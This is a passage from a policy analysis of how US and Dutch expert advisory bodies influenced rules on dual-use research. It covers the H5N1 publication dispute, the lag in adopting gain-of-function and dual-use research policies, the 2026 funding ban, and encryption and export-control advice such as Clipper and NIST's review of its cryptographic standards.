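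Congress did not pass a law in 2012, although it had done so after the AEC withheld the reactor advisers' letter in 1956. When Senator Joseph Lieberman asked the four witnesses at the April hearing whether new legislation was needed, none requested any. Inglesby saw no proposal that would substantially improve matters, and a Department of Homeland Security official wanted to gain experience with the new policy first. Asked whether the board might help the White House carry out the policy, Keim replied, "We do whatever the Administration asks us to do".

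### The Dutch export license

According to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, many officials in Fouchier's own country, the Netherlands, wanted to block publication outright but lacked the legal means, so they turned to export controls. A 2009 European Union regulation, meant to prevent the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, requires permission to export certain goods and technical information. The officials treated sending the paper to an American journal as an export. Van der Bruggen (2015), in *Gain-of-Function Debate*, notes that the government saw export control as its only instrument.

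Scudellari reports in *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?* that Fouchier at first said he was prepared to publish without a permit. He risked up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He then applied for the permit under protest. Government officials discussed the research with scientists and security experts from several countries at a closed meeting in The Hague. Four days later, on April 27, the minister for agriculture and foreign trade granted the permit, according to KFF.

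In its *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015), the European Society for Virology blames the license requirement for the seven weeks between the publication of Kawaoka's paper and Fouchier's. The requirement was probably one cause, since Fouchier could not submit his revised paper abroad until he had the license. But *Science* published the paper eight weeks after the government granted the license, and the board had also asked for further scientific clarifications.

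Erasmus Medical Center challenged the permit requirement on principle, but a court in Haarlem ruled for the government in September 2013. DutchNews' *Publishing research about disease-carrying virus needs export permit* (2013) reports the judges' view that publishing without a permit would have broken European rules on the spread of biological weapons. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that similar H5N1 studies in the Netherlands would also need permits under the ruling.

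An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled the ruling in mid-2015. (Van der Bruggen dates the decision to June 22, The Trench to July 15.) The judges held that Erasmus had no case because it had already received the license, so the lower court should not have ruled on whether the government was entitled to demand one. They did not decide that question themselves.

This left the law unclear. The European rules exempt basic research, and Fouchier claimed the exemption, although he had also described his work as a way to prevent or treat bird flu. No court made a final ruling on which description was right. Nor was it clear whether scientists would need a license to speak at a conference or to publish in a European journal, which people elsewhere could read online within minutes. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch political scientist who had worked on biosecurity policy, told The Trench that most people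 assumed the 2011 rules still applied. A researcher who objected would have to go to court before asking for a license.

Fouchier could lawfully have ignored the American board's advice, but defying the Dutch government's license requirement could have put him in prison. The government could have refused the license, but it approved the same paper that the board had approved four weeks earlier.

The Dutch government had legal power over publication, which the US board lacked, but it had no standing independent body like that board to advise it on such decisions. The science ministry asked the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences to examine how to assess dual-use research, and in 2013 the academy recommended a small permanent advisory board. The government rejected the idea in October 2014 because it thought its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der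 Bruggen objected that both offices belonged to the government and that dual-use research raised more than questions of export control.

### What the advice changed

HHS accepted the board's advice both times, in December to cut the papers and on April 19 to publish them. Collins (2012), in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, announced that he and the health secretary agreed with the board. The board therefore passes the agreement test both times, even though its two recommendations contradicted each other and the journals carried out only the second.

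The December advice more plausibly passes the adoption test. White House staff had been worried about the papers, but no public evidence shows that HHS had settled on redaction before the board proposed it. HHS then took up the proposal but never managed to carry it out. It is much more doubtful that the March advice passes. By then officials had largely given up on restricted access, and government briefers had warned board members about the political consequences of withholding the papers. The vote may have confirmed what officials already wanted, but establishing this would require their internal records from February and March.

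The board clearly delayed publication. Kawaoka's paper appeared 134 days after NIH announced the board's first recommendation, and Fouchier's appeared after 185 days. Peer review would have taken some of that time anyway, and the Dutch license probably took some of the rest, but the journals waited largely because of the board. The advice also led the authors to rewrite their papers. Keim and Fouchier both thought the delay was useful because it allowed a public debate. The board also tried to add restricted access as an option, but no one could put it into practice.

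The board was most successful at influencing people and organizations outside the agency it advises, and few committees have had as much effect of this kind. Two journals held back papers they were free to publish. The dispute the board started led flu researchers to stop some of their experiments for a year, and the WHO called its meeting to deal with the consequences. Inglesby told the senators that a major private research foundation had said it would also follow the new American policy. The board had this influence through a recommendation it later withdrew.

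The board's request did not keep the details of either study out of print. The editors wanted a working system for sharing the details with selected readers, but the WHO meeting thought none was possible in time, and the board could not create one itself. In its March findings, the board urged the government to build such a system quickly because it expected more research that should reach only some readers. Osterholm thought the next case might come soon. Fouchier had told the meeting about a further result that was not in his paper.

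## How long did the biosecurity board's advice take to become policy?

Besides its advice on the two bird flu papers, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) made three major sets of recommendations on general rules for dangerous biological research, in 2007, 2016 and 2023. The adoption lag, the time between the advice and a government policy, was about 59 months for the first set, 8 months for the second and 14 months for the third. Each policy took full effect only months after it was issued.

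### Three reports and three lags

The table separates the time the board took to give its advice from the time the government took to act on it. Most of the dates come from *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* (Epstein, 2025), and most of the rest come from NIH's list of the board's meetings.

| | Dual-use research | Gain-of-function research | Review of both sets of rules |
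|---|---|---|---|
| Board started | June 30, 2005 (its first meeting) | October 17, 2014 | January 23, 2020; restarted February 28, 2022 |
| Board recommended | April 19, 2007 | May 24, 2016 | March 6, 2023 |
| First policy | March 29, 2012 | January 9, 2017 | May 6, 2024 |
| Last step | September 24, 2014 (rules for institutions) | December 19, 2017 (HHS review procedure) | May 6, 2025 (planned effective date) |
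| Board's working time | 22 months | 19 months | 12 months, after a 25-month suspension |
| Lag to first policy | 59 months | 8 months | 14 months |
| Lag to last step | 89 months | 19 months | 26 months |

The 2007 date is approximate. NIH lists one board meeting that year, on April 19, and the lag in the table starts from that date. The written report came out later that year, so the lag from publication was slightly shorter.

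### Five years to define dual-use research of concern

The 2007 report proposed a process for reviewing dual-use research of concern (DURC), meaning research that others could directly misapply to cause harm. Carrie Wolinetz, who once ran the NIH office that supports the board, told senators that the greatest challenge was agreeing on a definition of DURC. She recalled that experts could not find wording that would cover the dangerous studies without also covering many low-risk ones (*Oversight of U.S. Taxpayer Funded High-Risk Virus Research*, Wolinetz, 2024).

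Federal agencies settled on a compromise in 2012. A study needed closer review only if it used one of 15 listed pathogens and toxins and might produce one of seven listed effects. Reviewers then applied the board's definition to those studies. The list made the policy workable, but Wolinetz points out that anyone who did not work with the 15 agents could ignore it.

Disagreement among experts therefore explains part of the five-year lag, but probably not all of it, because officials issued the compromise within five months of the board's first vote against publishing the bird flu papers in full. The companion policy for universities and other institutions took another two and a half years, and NIH gave its grantees until September 2015 to comply.

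### The new board of 2014

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. Much of it is routine. The policy dispute is about work that could make a pathogen more dangerous to people.

In February 2013, 14 months after NIH announced the board's objection to the bird flu papers, HHS adopted its first review rules for experiments that might make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. It did so without a report from the board. NIH drafted the rules and asked flu researchers for comments at a workshop. Officials above the funding agency had to check each proposal against seven criteria and could block it. One criterion was that the virus could arise through natural evolution. Epstein considers this the most important, because a pathogen that is very unlikely to evolve naturally threatens people only if a laboratory makes it.

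The board held no listed meeting between November 2012 and October 2014. In July 2014, NIH replaced the eleven founding members who were still serving. They had served for about nine years, so some turnover was overdue by the standard of the current charter, which sets terms of up to four years. But replacing them all at once removed much of the board's experience of the bird flu case just before the same questions came up again.

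In 2014, federal laboratories reported that they had shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and contaminated a mild strain of flu with H5N1. After these accidents, the White House paused funding on October 17 for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. The pause was to last until the government had a new policy. The biosecurity board met five days after the pause began.

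### What the 2016 report added

The board took 19 months, partly because it was waiting for evidence. The government had hired a contractor, Gryphon Scientific, to analyze the risks and benefits of the research. The company produced a draft in December 2015 and a final analysis of about 1,100 pages in April 2016. The board made its recommendations the next month. During the 19 months, the board held six public meetings and the National Academies held two symposia.

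The board's main contribution was to define risky work by its expected result instead of by a list of pathogens. Officials would review any experiment reasonably expected to create a pathogen likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in people, whatever organism the scientists started with. Epstein calls this a "significant advance". The White House guidance of January 2017 adopted the definition almost unchanged. Since earlier rules had named particular viruses, this part of the advice passes the adoption test.

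Other parts of the advice are weaker evidence of influence. The board modeled its review process on the HHS framework of 2013, so the government was partly agreeing with itself when it accepted the process. The guidance also departed from the advice in several places:

- The board had mentioned disease surveillance and vaccine production as work that would generally not need review. The guidance exempted both outright.
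- The board wanted scientists to study only pathogens that could arise naturally. The guidance required a "credible source of a potential future human pandemic", which could include an engineered pathogen.
- The board wanted researchers to share results broadly. The guidance asked them to communicate results responsibly.
- The board wanted officials to combine these rules with the DURC policies. The government kept them separate.

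The White House published the guidance eleven days before President Obama left office, which may help explain the short lag. The funding pause continued because the White House science office could only recommend that departments write their own procedures. HHS published its procedure on December 19, 2017, and NIH lifted the pause, 38 months after it began.

### Four reviews in seven years

Even a policy that follows advice closely may have little effect. Epstein reports that HHS reviewed only four proposals under the 2017 procedure. This small number surprised people who had helped to write the policy. HHS approved two proposals in 2018 with changes to reduce the risks, funded only the less dangerous parts of one submitted in 2019, and rejected one submitted in 2024.

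A survey of biosafety professionals suggests that officials may have missed some relevant research. Of the 361 who answered, 63 said their institution conducted research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Several of the 63 may have worked at the same institution, and some may have misunderstood the definition. But if even a modest share were right, officials never saw most of the research the board wanted them to examine.

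NIH's grant for work at the Wuhan Institute of Virology showed how much depended on the funding agency's judgment. Researchers there combined parts of different bat coronaviruses and tested the resulting viruses in mice that carried a human receptor. NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor the 2017 procedure applied, though it required the researchers to stop and report if an engineered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. Epstein thinks NIH was entitled to make that decision, because applying the definition required subjective judgment. NIH has said that the viruses in this project were genetically too different from the COVID-19 virus to have produced it. The dispute nevertheless revived interest in the rules.

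### What became of the 2023 recommendations

In January 2020, HHS asked the board the fairly narrow question of how to balance security with openness about the dangerous research it reviewed. The work stopped almost immediately so that members could help with the COVID-19 response. HHS reconvened the board in February 2022 and asked it to review both the DURC and the pandemic pathogen policies. The board held two public meetings that spring and summer and issued preliminary recommendations in September. It approved its report with minor changes on January 27, 2023, according to Dev's *NSABB Recommends New Biosecurity Oversight Framework*.

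The draft contained 13 recommendations, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research*. The table compares the main ones with the policy the White House issued in May 2024.

| The board's recommendation | The 2024 policy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Combine the DURC and pandemic pathogen rules | One policy replaced three | Adopted |
| Cover moderately virulent pathogens as well as highly virulent ones | Covered pathogens likely to cause "moderate to severe" disease | Adopted |
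| Cover moderately transmissible pathogens | Dropped the degree of transmissibility and kept the test of wide, uncontrollable spread | Altered, with a similar effect |
| Require a likely "severe threat" to public health, health systems or national security | Required a "significant threat", a lower bar | Altered |
| End the exemptions for surveillance and vaccine work | Ended them | Adopted |
| Clarify the term "enhanced potential pandemic pathogen" | Introduced a new term and specified that the starting organism does not matter | Adopted |
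| Explain the duties of researchers and institutions | Set them out in the policy and its guidance | Adopted |
| Consider similar review for agricultural pathogens | Gave more attention to animals and plants, but limited the pandemic category to human disease | Partly adopted |
| Make reviews more transparent | Gave the public little detail about risky projects | Largely dropped |
| Reword two of the conditions for funding | Mostly kept the old wording | Dropped |

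By this count the board did well, although some of the successes are small wording changes. It did worst on transparency, which HHS had originally asked it about. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported in The New York Times that the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, a longtime critic of the government's rules, gave the policy an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information. Transparency is difficult partly because officials review proposals before funding them, when grant applications are still confidential.

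The White House also narrowed the range of research that would need review. In September 2023, it asked for comments on how to narrow it after scientists complained that the board's proposals would hamper routine work, according to a news report reprinted in Awesome Capital's *White House seeks input on tightening rules for risky pathogen research* (2023). The University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024) notes that the final rules covered more studies than the old ones but were narrower than the 2023 proposal.

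The 2024 policy's most important change was to leave out the condition that a pathogen must be a credible source of a future pandemic. The board had not requested this and had suggested only minor changes to the list of conditions. The policy still required the potential benefits to justify the risks, but Epstein fears that researchers could now defend a dangerous experiment by arguing that the basic knowledge it produced might someday prove useful. He finds the omission difficult to explain.

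Two of the adopted recommendations took much longer than 14 months. In a 2016 report, the board had already asked for a combined policy and said that officials should review any study creating a sufficiently dangerous pathogen, which ruled out automatic exemptions. Both became policy almost eight years later.

Congress also contributed to the 2024 policy. In December 2022, while the board was finishing its report, Congress required the White House science office to establish or update a government-wide policy on such pathogens and gave it the authority to bind recipients of federal money. The act let the science office decide the policy's scope, and the board's details were useful for that decision.

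### The 2025 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14292 on May 5, 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect. The order gave the White House science office 120 days, until September 2, to revise or replace that policy. In the meantime, agencies had to stop funding what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research. According to a June NIH notice quoted by the University of Maine, NIH would end support for such work in countries of concern or countries with inadequate oversight, and suspend support for the rest at least until the new policy took effect.

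Some researchers welcomed tighter rules, but several thought the order's wording was vague and too broad, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. The suspensions gave them some reason for concern. The Chinese news site Huxiu, in *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), reports that about half of the 40 projects paused in 2025 involved tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The replacement policy bears the date July 20, 2026, more than ten months after the deadline.

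### The prohibition of July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A project falls under the ban if it seeks, achieves or carries a substantial risk of achieving one of seven outcomes and could also cause "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes include making a biological agent more harmful or transmissible, weakening immunity to it, changing which species it infects, and recreating an extinct agent. The ban also covers mirror organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of the molecules that life normally uses.

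The seven outcomes closely follow the seven effects in the 2012 DURC policy. Under that policy, research with one of these effects could be reviewed only if it involved one of 15 agents, but it can now be banned whichever biological agent it involves. The government kept some of the early advisers' categories but used them for a purpose that neither the Fink committee nor the board had recommended.

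A project that might have one of these outcomes can still get federal money if reviewers find that it does not meet the definition of dangerous research. The line between such projects and dangerous research is unclear. Reviewers must judge whether the consequences for society could be serious and, according to a footnote, weigh the possible benefits for medical countermeasures. Lipsitch said the policy's implementation could "range from too permissive to too restrictive" (quoted in Society of Environmental Journalists, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). The American Society for Microbiology warned that shutting down such broad categories of research would weaken the country's response to outbreaks (CIDRAP, *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*).

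The ban applies only to federal funding. Institutions that receive federal life sciences funding must report relevant private projects to the government each year, but the policy states that stopping all such work would require a new law. The policy also bars funding for research in countries of concern and requires a risk assessment for other work abroad.

### The independent review body

Federal funding agencies must create a single "independent third-party review body" for the borderline projects. Its members are to be officials and experts, from inside or outside government, in fields ranging from microbiology to law enforcement and ethics. The government must publish their names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest.

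A project goes through several stages before it reaches them:

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the work is, or might be, dangerous gain-of-function research.
2. If it might be, the researcher and a local committee of at least five people make an initial assessment of risks and benefits.
3. If an agency is considering funding the project, they prepare a full assessment and a plan that keeps the work within the rules.
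4. The review body makes a recommendation, within 90 days if practicable. It has at most 30 days in an expedited case, such as a public health emergency.
5. The agency decides whether to fund the work.

Agencies must wait for this recommendation, as nuclear regulators had to wait for their reactor advisers. The policy describes the body's advice as a final recommendation but leaves the funding decision to the agency. Some bills in Congress would instead create a review board with binding powers. The body must report publicly on its recommendations once a year, which would give outsiders more information than they got under the 2017 procedure.

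The body may also audit up to 25 percent of researchers' statements that their work falls outside the policy. If a statement is false, the institution can lose its current funding and up to five years of eligibility for federal life sciences money. These audits could address a serious weakness of the 2017 procedure, under which outside reviewers saw a project only if the funding agency referred it. But the policy sets no minimum, so the body could comply without auditing anything.

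The body's independence will depend on its members. The agencies that fund the research will establish it, and officials may sit on it. Members must have no conflicts of interest, which offers some protection, but the policy does not specify who appoints them or how long they serve.

The agencies had until October 18, 2026, to create the body. By early December, they had apparently not announced publicly that it existed. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the suspension of scientists' projects ends only when both the body and the agencies' guidance are in place. The policy sets the deadline for the guidance at 120 days (November 17) in one section and 180 days (January 16, 2027) in another. In early September, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged research as paused.

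### The board's condition in 2026

The biosecurity board had no visible role in the new policy. The 12-page text doesn't mention the board, and NIH lists no board meeting between the order and the policy. Officials could have consulted members privately, and NIH's list is incomplete, since it omits the closed meeting of March 2012. The policy covered the oversight of dual-use biomedical research, the same subject Congress had assigned to the board in 2022, but Congress had required only that the board exist, not that anyone consult it.

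The board had little capacity to help. As of September 2026, NIH still listed only five voting members, two of whom, Syra Madad and Dennis Metzger, had led working groups for the 2023 report. The last listed meeting was on November 21, 2024, although the expected number under its charter is about three a year. Its planned staff support is one employee working one day a week.

It is also unclear whether the board can legally meet. HHS filed the board's two-year charter on April 7, 2024, and NIH's page still showed that version five months after it should have expired. HHS may have renewed the charter without updating the page. If HHS did not renew it, the board cannot conduct business.

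The board's unfinished assignment is to find ways to reduce the risks of AI models in biology. It covers tests of how well AI models can help with specific dangerous tasks, checks on who is using a model, and ways to give researchers access to a model without fully releasing it. NIH's page lists this as current work but lists no report on it. The latest board report on the page is from March 2023.

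Officials based the assignment on the goals and definitions of the 2024 policy, which the July 2026 policy replaced. The new policy leaves purely computational research outside the ban unless it involves a country, institution or person of concern. It also makes the White House science office responsible for convening a group of government agencies to monitor AI in biology. Officials have therefore taken on part of the task they gave to outside experts, but they have not publicly withdrawn the request.

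### Are committees the reason policy is slow?

The board was a substantial source of delay, even if one leaves out the suspension for COVID-19 and subtracts nothing for the wait for Gryphon's analysis. Across the three cases, the board worked for 53 months, while the government took 81 months to issue the first policies and 134 to complete the last steps. But the 2007 report accounts for most of the government's total. In the other two cases, the board worked for 31 months and the government took 22 to issue a policy.

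Officials wrote the 2026 policy without public advice from the board. They took 14.5 months from the order to the policy, about the same as the 14 months they had needed after receiving the board's 2023 report. HHS's 2013 framework for H5N1 also took about 14 months. These policies differed in scope, and three examples cannot establish a normal duration, but they suggest that omitting the board might save the year or so it spends on a report and still leave more than a year of work inside the government.

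Much of the work of turning advice into policy is deciding exactly which experiments are too dangerous and getting many agencies to agree. Officials can stop research much faster because they can halt a broad category and sort out the details later. In 2014, they paused funding within months of the laboratory accidents, then took more than three years to settle the rules for resuming. NIH issued its first notice, *Implementation Update* (2025), two days after Trump signed the order, but the flagged projects were still on hold sixteen months later.

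Political pressure probably sped up the policies of 2012 and January 2017. A formal deadline had less effect in 2025, when the White House missed its own deadline by 321 days.

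## What have expert advisers done about encryption and export controls?

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank transfers, medical records and trade secrets, but it also hides the messages of criminals and foreign militaries from police and intelligence agencies. This makes it dual-use. It also divides the government, because some agencies want strong encryption for their own data while others want to read what people encrypt. For decades the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export.

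In 1993 a US statutory board objected to a government encryption plan, but officials went ahead with it. In 2014 another statutory committee persuaded the government's standards agency to change how it writes encryption standards. The Commerce Department's committees on export controls work mostly in secret, and there is little public evidence of what their advice has changed.

### A board that could raise its own subjects

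The Computer Security Act of 1987 created the Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board to advise the Commerce Department and its standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The secretary of commerce appointed a chairman and 12 members. Four came from the computer and telecommunications industry, four were outside experts who did not work for equipment makers, and four were federal officials. At least one official had to come from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's own.

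The act required the board to identify emerging problems and report to committees of Congress as well as to agencies, so it could raise issues without being asked. In March 1992 it unanimously called for a public national review of encryption, to be finished by June 1993. Willis Ware, a RAND Corporation researcher who chaired the board, recalls in *Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board Testimony* (1994) that the members saw many groups with legitimate but conflicting interests, including intelligence agencies, police, companies and private computer users.

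The Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board's formal authority covered only unclassified federal computer systems, according to its annual report for 1994. Much of the dispute over encryption, however, concerned private users.

### The Clipper chip

On April 16, 1993, the White House announced a voluntary program built around Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones. ACM (1994), a society of computing professionals, explains in a study of the plan that the NSA had designed both the system and its secret algorithm. Each chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each hold part of it in escrow. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both parts and decode the calls.

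Ware testified that the announcement was "a complete surprise to the Board". NIST (1994) told a Senate subcommittee that the idea had been in development for about five years, mostly at the NSA. The other board members therefore had no warning, even though the NSA had a guaranteed seat on the board.

In May 1993, NIST's deputy director asked the board to collect public views. It heard two days of statements in June and received 58 written submissions. The members concluded that the government had not convincingly described the problem Clipper was meant to solve. They also objected that nobody had examined its full cost, that it did not meet the software industry's needs, and that it raised unresolved legal questions. They thought existing export controls hurt American companies without stopping foreigners from making and using encryption.

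In a second resolution, the Computer System Security and Privacy Advisory Board (1993) called key escrow "a dramatic change in the nation's information infrastructure". But it accepted that some government purchases could not wait, and officials had already committed to buying a first batch of 9,000 Clipper telephones. After four more days of hearings, the board repeated its objections in September and added that people might be unable to sell or use Clipper products worldwide.

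| What the board asked for | What happened |
|---|---|
| A public national review by June 1993 | NIST began preparations but could not conduct the review alone. Congress ordered a study by the National Research Council in late 1993 |
| No approval of a federal standard for digital signatures until the review was complete | The commerce secretary approved the standard in May 1994 |
| No new encryption standard until officials had resolved the conflicts between security, business and individual interests | The Commerce Department approved the Clipper standard in February 1994 |
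| Consideration of alternatives, including software | Vice President Al Gore agreed to explore them in July 1994, but the workshops stalled within months |

In June 1994, the board told NIST that officials had still not adequately addressed several of its concerns.

### Why Clipper failed

On the main question, the board's advice failed both the agreement and adoption tests. The government's later retreat had several causes. *White House retreats on Clipper* (McCandlish, 1994) reports that Gore wrote to Representative Maria Cantwell just before the House debated her bill on encryption exports, limiting Clipper to voice communications. The prospect of losing control of export policy gave the White House a more immediate reason to compromise than the board's resolutions did. ACM's policy committee, USACM (1994), called for Clipper's withdrawal the same month. Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T,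 had found that users could defeat the escrow feature, and few private customers bought Clipper telephones.

The board probably helped these opponents by giving them a public record to use. It had collected objections from industry, academics and privacy advocates, and its members included a serving NSA official, so the administration could not easily dismiss it as a lobby. But one member had a commercial interest in an alternative. When Walker (1994) testified to Congress as a board member, his company was developing key escrow software, which he demonstrated to the board that September.

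Congress considered giving the board a stronger role. Representative George Brown's Encryption Standards and Procedures Act of 1994 grew out of a staff draft that would have let the board review any encryption standard before the government issued it. The bill did not become law.

In December 1993, the board said the National Research Council study "best accomplishes our repeated calls for a national review". Those calls may have persuaded Congress, but many others were also demanding a review, and the board's approval of the study is not evidence that its calls had any effect.

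The council published its report in 1996, nearly three years after the board's deadline. It opposed any law against using encryption within the United States and recommended gradually loosening export controls. It also advised the government not to promote key escrow aggressively before gaining more experience with it. The committee, most of whose members had security clearances, concluded that the public could debate encryption policy without classified information. The biosecurity board's members never had a similar assurance about the intelligence they heard on bird flu.

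Later that year President Clinton moved most commercial encryption from the State Department's munitions controls to the Commerce Department's dual-use controls. In 2000 the government lifted most of the remaining restrictions on ordinary products. These changes were close to what the council and the board had recommended, but companies had spent years lobbying for them, and foreign competitors were already selling strong encryption.

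### The 2014 review of NIST's standards

The next major dispute was over Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST included in its official guidance in 2006. Encryption software uses random numbers to make keys, so someone who can predict the numbers may be able to work out the keys. The generator relied on fixed constants, and in 2007 two Microsoft researchers showed publicly that whoever chose the constants could have kept secret information that let them predict its output.

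In 2013, news organizations reported that the NSA had used its influence over NIST to insert a backdoor into a random number generator in a NIST standard. The reports were based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. NIST told people to stop using the generator. That autumn its director, Patrick Gallagher, asked the Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, a statutory committee that reviews NIST's work, to examine how the agency developed its encryption standards.

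The committee set up a panel of seven outside experts. Help Net Security's *NIST's cryptographic material under review* lists their affiliations as Google, Microsoft, Visa, Princeton, MIT, a Belgian university and an American standards organization. Each expert gave an individual assessment. A subcommittee used these to draft a report, and the full committee voted on it on July 14, 2014, according to the meeting's minutes (NIST 2014).

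The reviewers found that NIST had ignored warnings about the generator because it lacked expertise in some areas of cryptography and trusted the NSA too much, as Computerworld's *Overreliance on the NSA led to weak crypto standard, NIST advisers find* reports. The Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014) made three main recommendations:

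- NIST should hire more cryptographers.
- It should adopt clearer procedures to keep its work open to outside scrutiny.
- It could still ask the NSA for advice, but it needed enough expertise to judge that advice and reject it when necessary.

NIST published a first draft of its new procedures in February 2014, before the committee reported. According to TechRaptor, it changed the draft in response to the report. In February 2015 it published a separate account of what it was doing about the recommendations (NIST 2015). The final version, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (Regenscheid 2016), appeared 20 months after the committee's vote.

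The advice only partly passes the adoption test. NIST had already decided to reform its procedures, and it removed the suspect generator from its draft guidance in April 2014, so the committee deserves credit for neither decision. The committee's clearest contribution was to the second draft. Its recommendation on staff was probably harder to carry out than the one on procedures, because it needed money and NIST had to compete with the NSA and technology companies for the same specialists.

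The review also came seven years after the Microsoft researchers' warning. NIST had not dropped the generator before the leak, despite technical criticism and the existence of a statutory committee.

### The Commerce Department's export control committees

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which dual-use products and technologies need an export license. Its technical advisory committees help set the thresholds, such as how powerful a chip must be before the controls apply.

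The older committees date from a system designed for companies. Under the Export Administration Act of 1979, a substantial part of an affected industry could request a committee, and the secretary of commerce had to appoint one if the technology was hard to evaluate. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation, industry members can serve no more than four consecutive years, and each committee elects its own chair. Most members work for companies whose products the government controls or may control. A roster of the bureau's materials committee, for example, includes an executive of the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience and employees of Deloitte and the defense contractor RTX.

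Advisers from industry often know things that officials do not, including what a factory can make, which specifications matter and whether a foreign company already sells an equivalent. The existence of a foreign equivalent can decide whether a control is worth having, as it did with encryption. But these advisers' employers lose sales when the bureau tightens a control.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which replaced most of the 1979 act, requires a committee on emerging technology. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Emerging Technology Technical Advisory Committee Charter* (2026), the committee is to identify important technologies that may develop over the next five or ten years. Its members, who can number up to 50, receive neither pay nor travel expenses. They must sign a nondisclosure agreement, and the most sensitive work requires a top-secret clearance or its Energy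 Department equivalent. Members from outside government serve as representatives, not as special government employees. The bureau expects to spend $27,498 a year on the committee.

The 2018 act exempts this committee from FACA's rules on open meetings and public records, but the bureau still holds short open sessions. According to its notice of a meeting on June 2, 2026, the open session would last about 15 minutes and the closed session up to six and a half hours. In the closed session, members were to discuss possible changes to export controls and suggest uncontrolled technologies that the government should control.

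### Looking for an effect on chip controls

The closest public example of advice on advanced chips is from June 2024. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Advisory Group Drafting Papers on FDP Rule, Chip Controls Challenges* (2024) reports that the bureau's committee on regulations and procedures was preparing two papers, one on the chip controls and one on the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. A member said that parts of that rule needed refining and that companies lacked adequate guidance. The bureau has since changed its chip controls several times but has not publicly attributed any change to these papers.

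The dates suggest that a second possible example, the revocation of the AI Diffusion Rule, was not the result of committee influence. The January 2025 rule sorted countries into three tiers for exports of advanced chips and some AI models. Officials announced in May 2025 that they would rescind it, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). In June 2025, the trade consultant Felice Laird used a committee's public session to urge the bureau to replace or formally revoke the rule. She said she never received a response. The bureau formally revoked the rule in November 2026, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

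The November 2026 rule also restricts chip exports to foreign data centers that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and certain other countries. The emerging technology committee may have discussed such a measure in closed session, where outsiders cannot trace the committee's influence.

### Shorter meetings and fewer committees

The public sessions used to last for hours. The bureau shortened them in the summer of 2025, and at five consecutive committee meetings they lasted less than a minute each, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025). One in September lasted 36 seconds. Callers could not speak, although the bureau's meeting notices still said that the public could make oral statements. The change followed a June meeting at which an employee told the audience about a planned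 rule on the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

Matthew Borman, a former senior official at the bureau, said the open sessions had given staff nonmembers' views. Another former official recalled useful advice from two freight forwarders who had dialed in. Laird was less sure of the sessions' value because senior officials rarely attended.

The bureau then canceled all seven committee meetings scheduled for October through December 2025. The long government shutdown was probably the reason for six of the cancellations, but the seventh meeting was scheduled for December 9, almost four weeks after the shutdown ended.

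The number of committees has also fallen. The Bureau of Industry and Security had seven in April 2021, according to its *Technical Advisory Committees; Notice of Recruitment of Members* (2021), and six in 2025. By late 2026, its *Technical Advisory Committees (TAC)* page listed only two, the statutory one on emerging technology and a new one on deregulation and simplification. The new committee's own page gave its membership as "coming soon". The list no longer included the committee on information systems, which had covered electronics, computers and telecommunications.

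### What agencies lose by ignoring advice

NIST had the most to lose by ignoring its advisers. Companies and foreign governments can choose other encryption standards, so NIST needs them to trust its work. Gallagher told the outside experts that trust in the agency's procedures was "critical" to its role in international standards (NIST). A review by respected cryptographers was one of the few ways to regain that trust, and the agency could hardly ask for one and then reject its main recommendations.

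Clipper also depended on voluntary use, but the White House didn't treat the board's approval as necessary. It could issue the standard and buy the first telephones without that approval. The board's objections became harder to ignore once customers and legislators shared them.

Companies must obey export controls whether or not they trust the people who wrote them, so the Bureau of Industry and Security has less need of an advisory committee's endorsement. It needs technical knowledge, but it can also get that from license applications, written comments and private meetings with companies. The committees' expertise therefore gives them influence only if officials want their advice.

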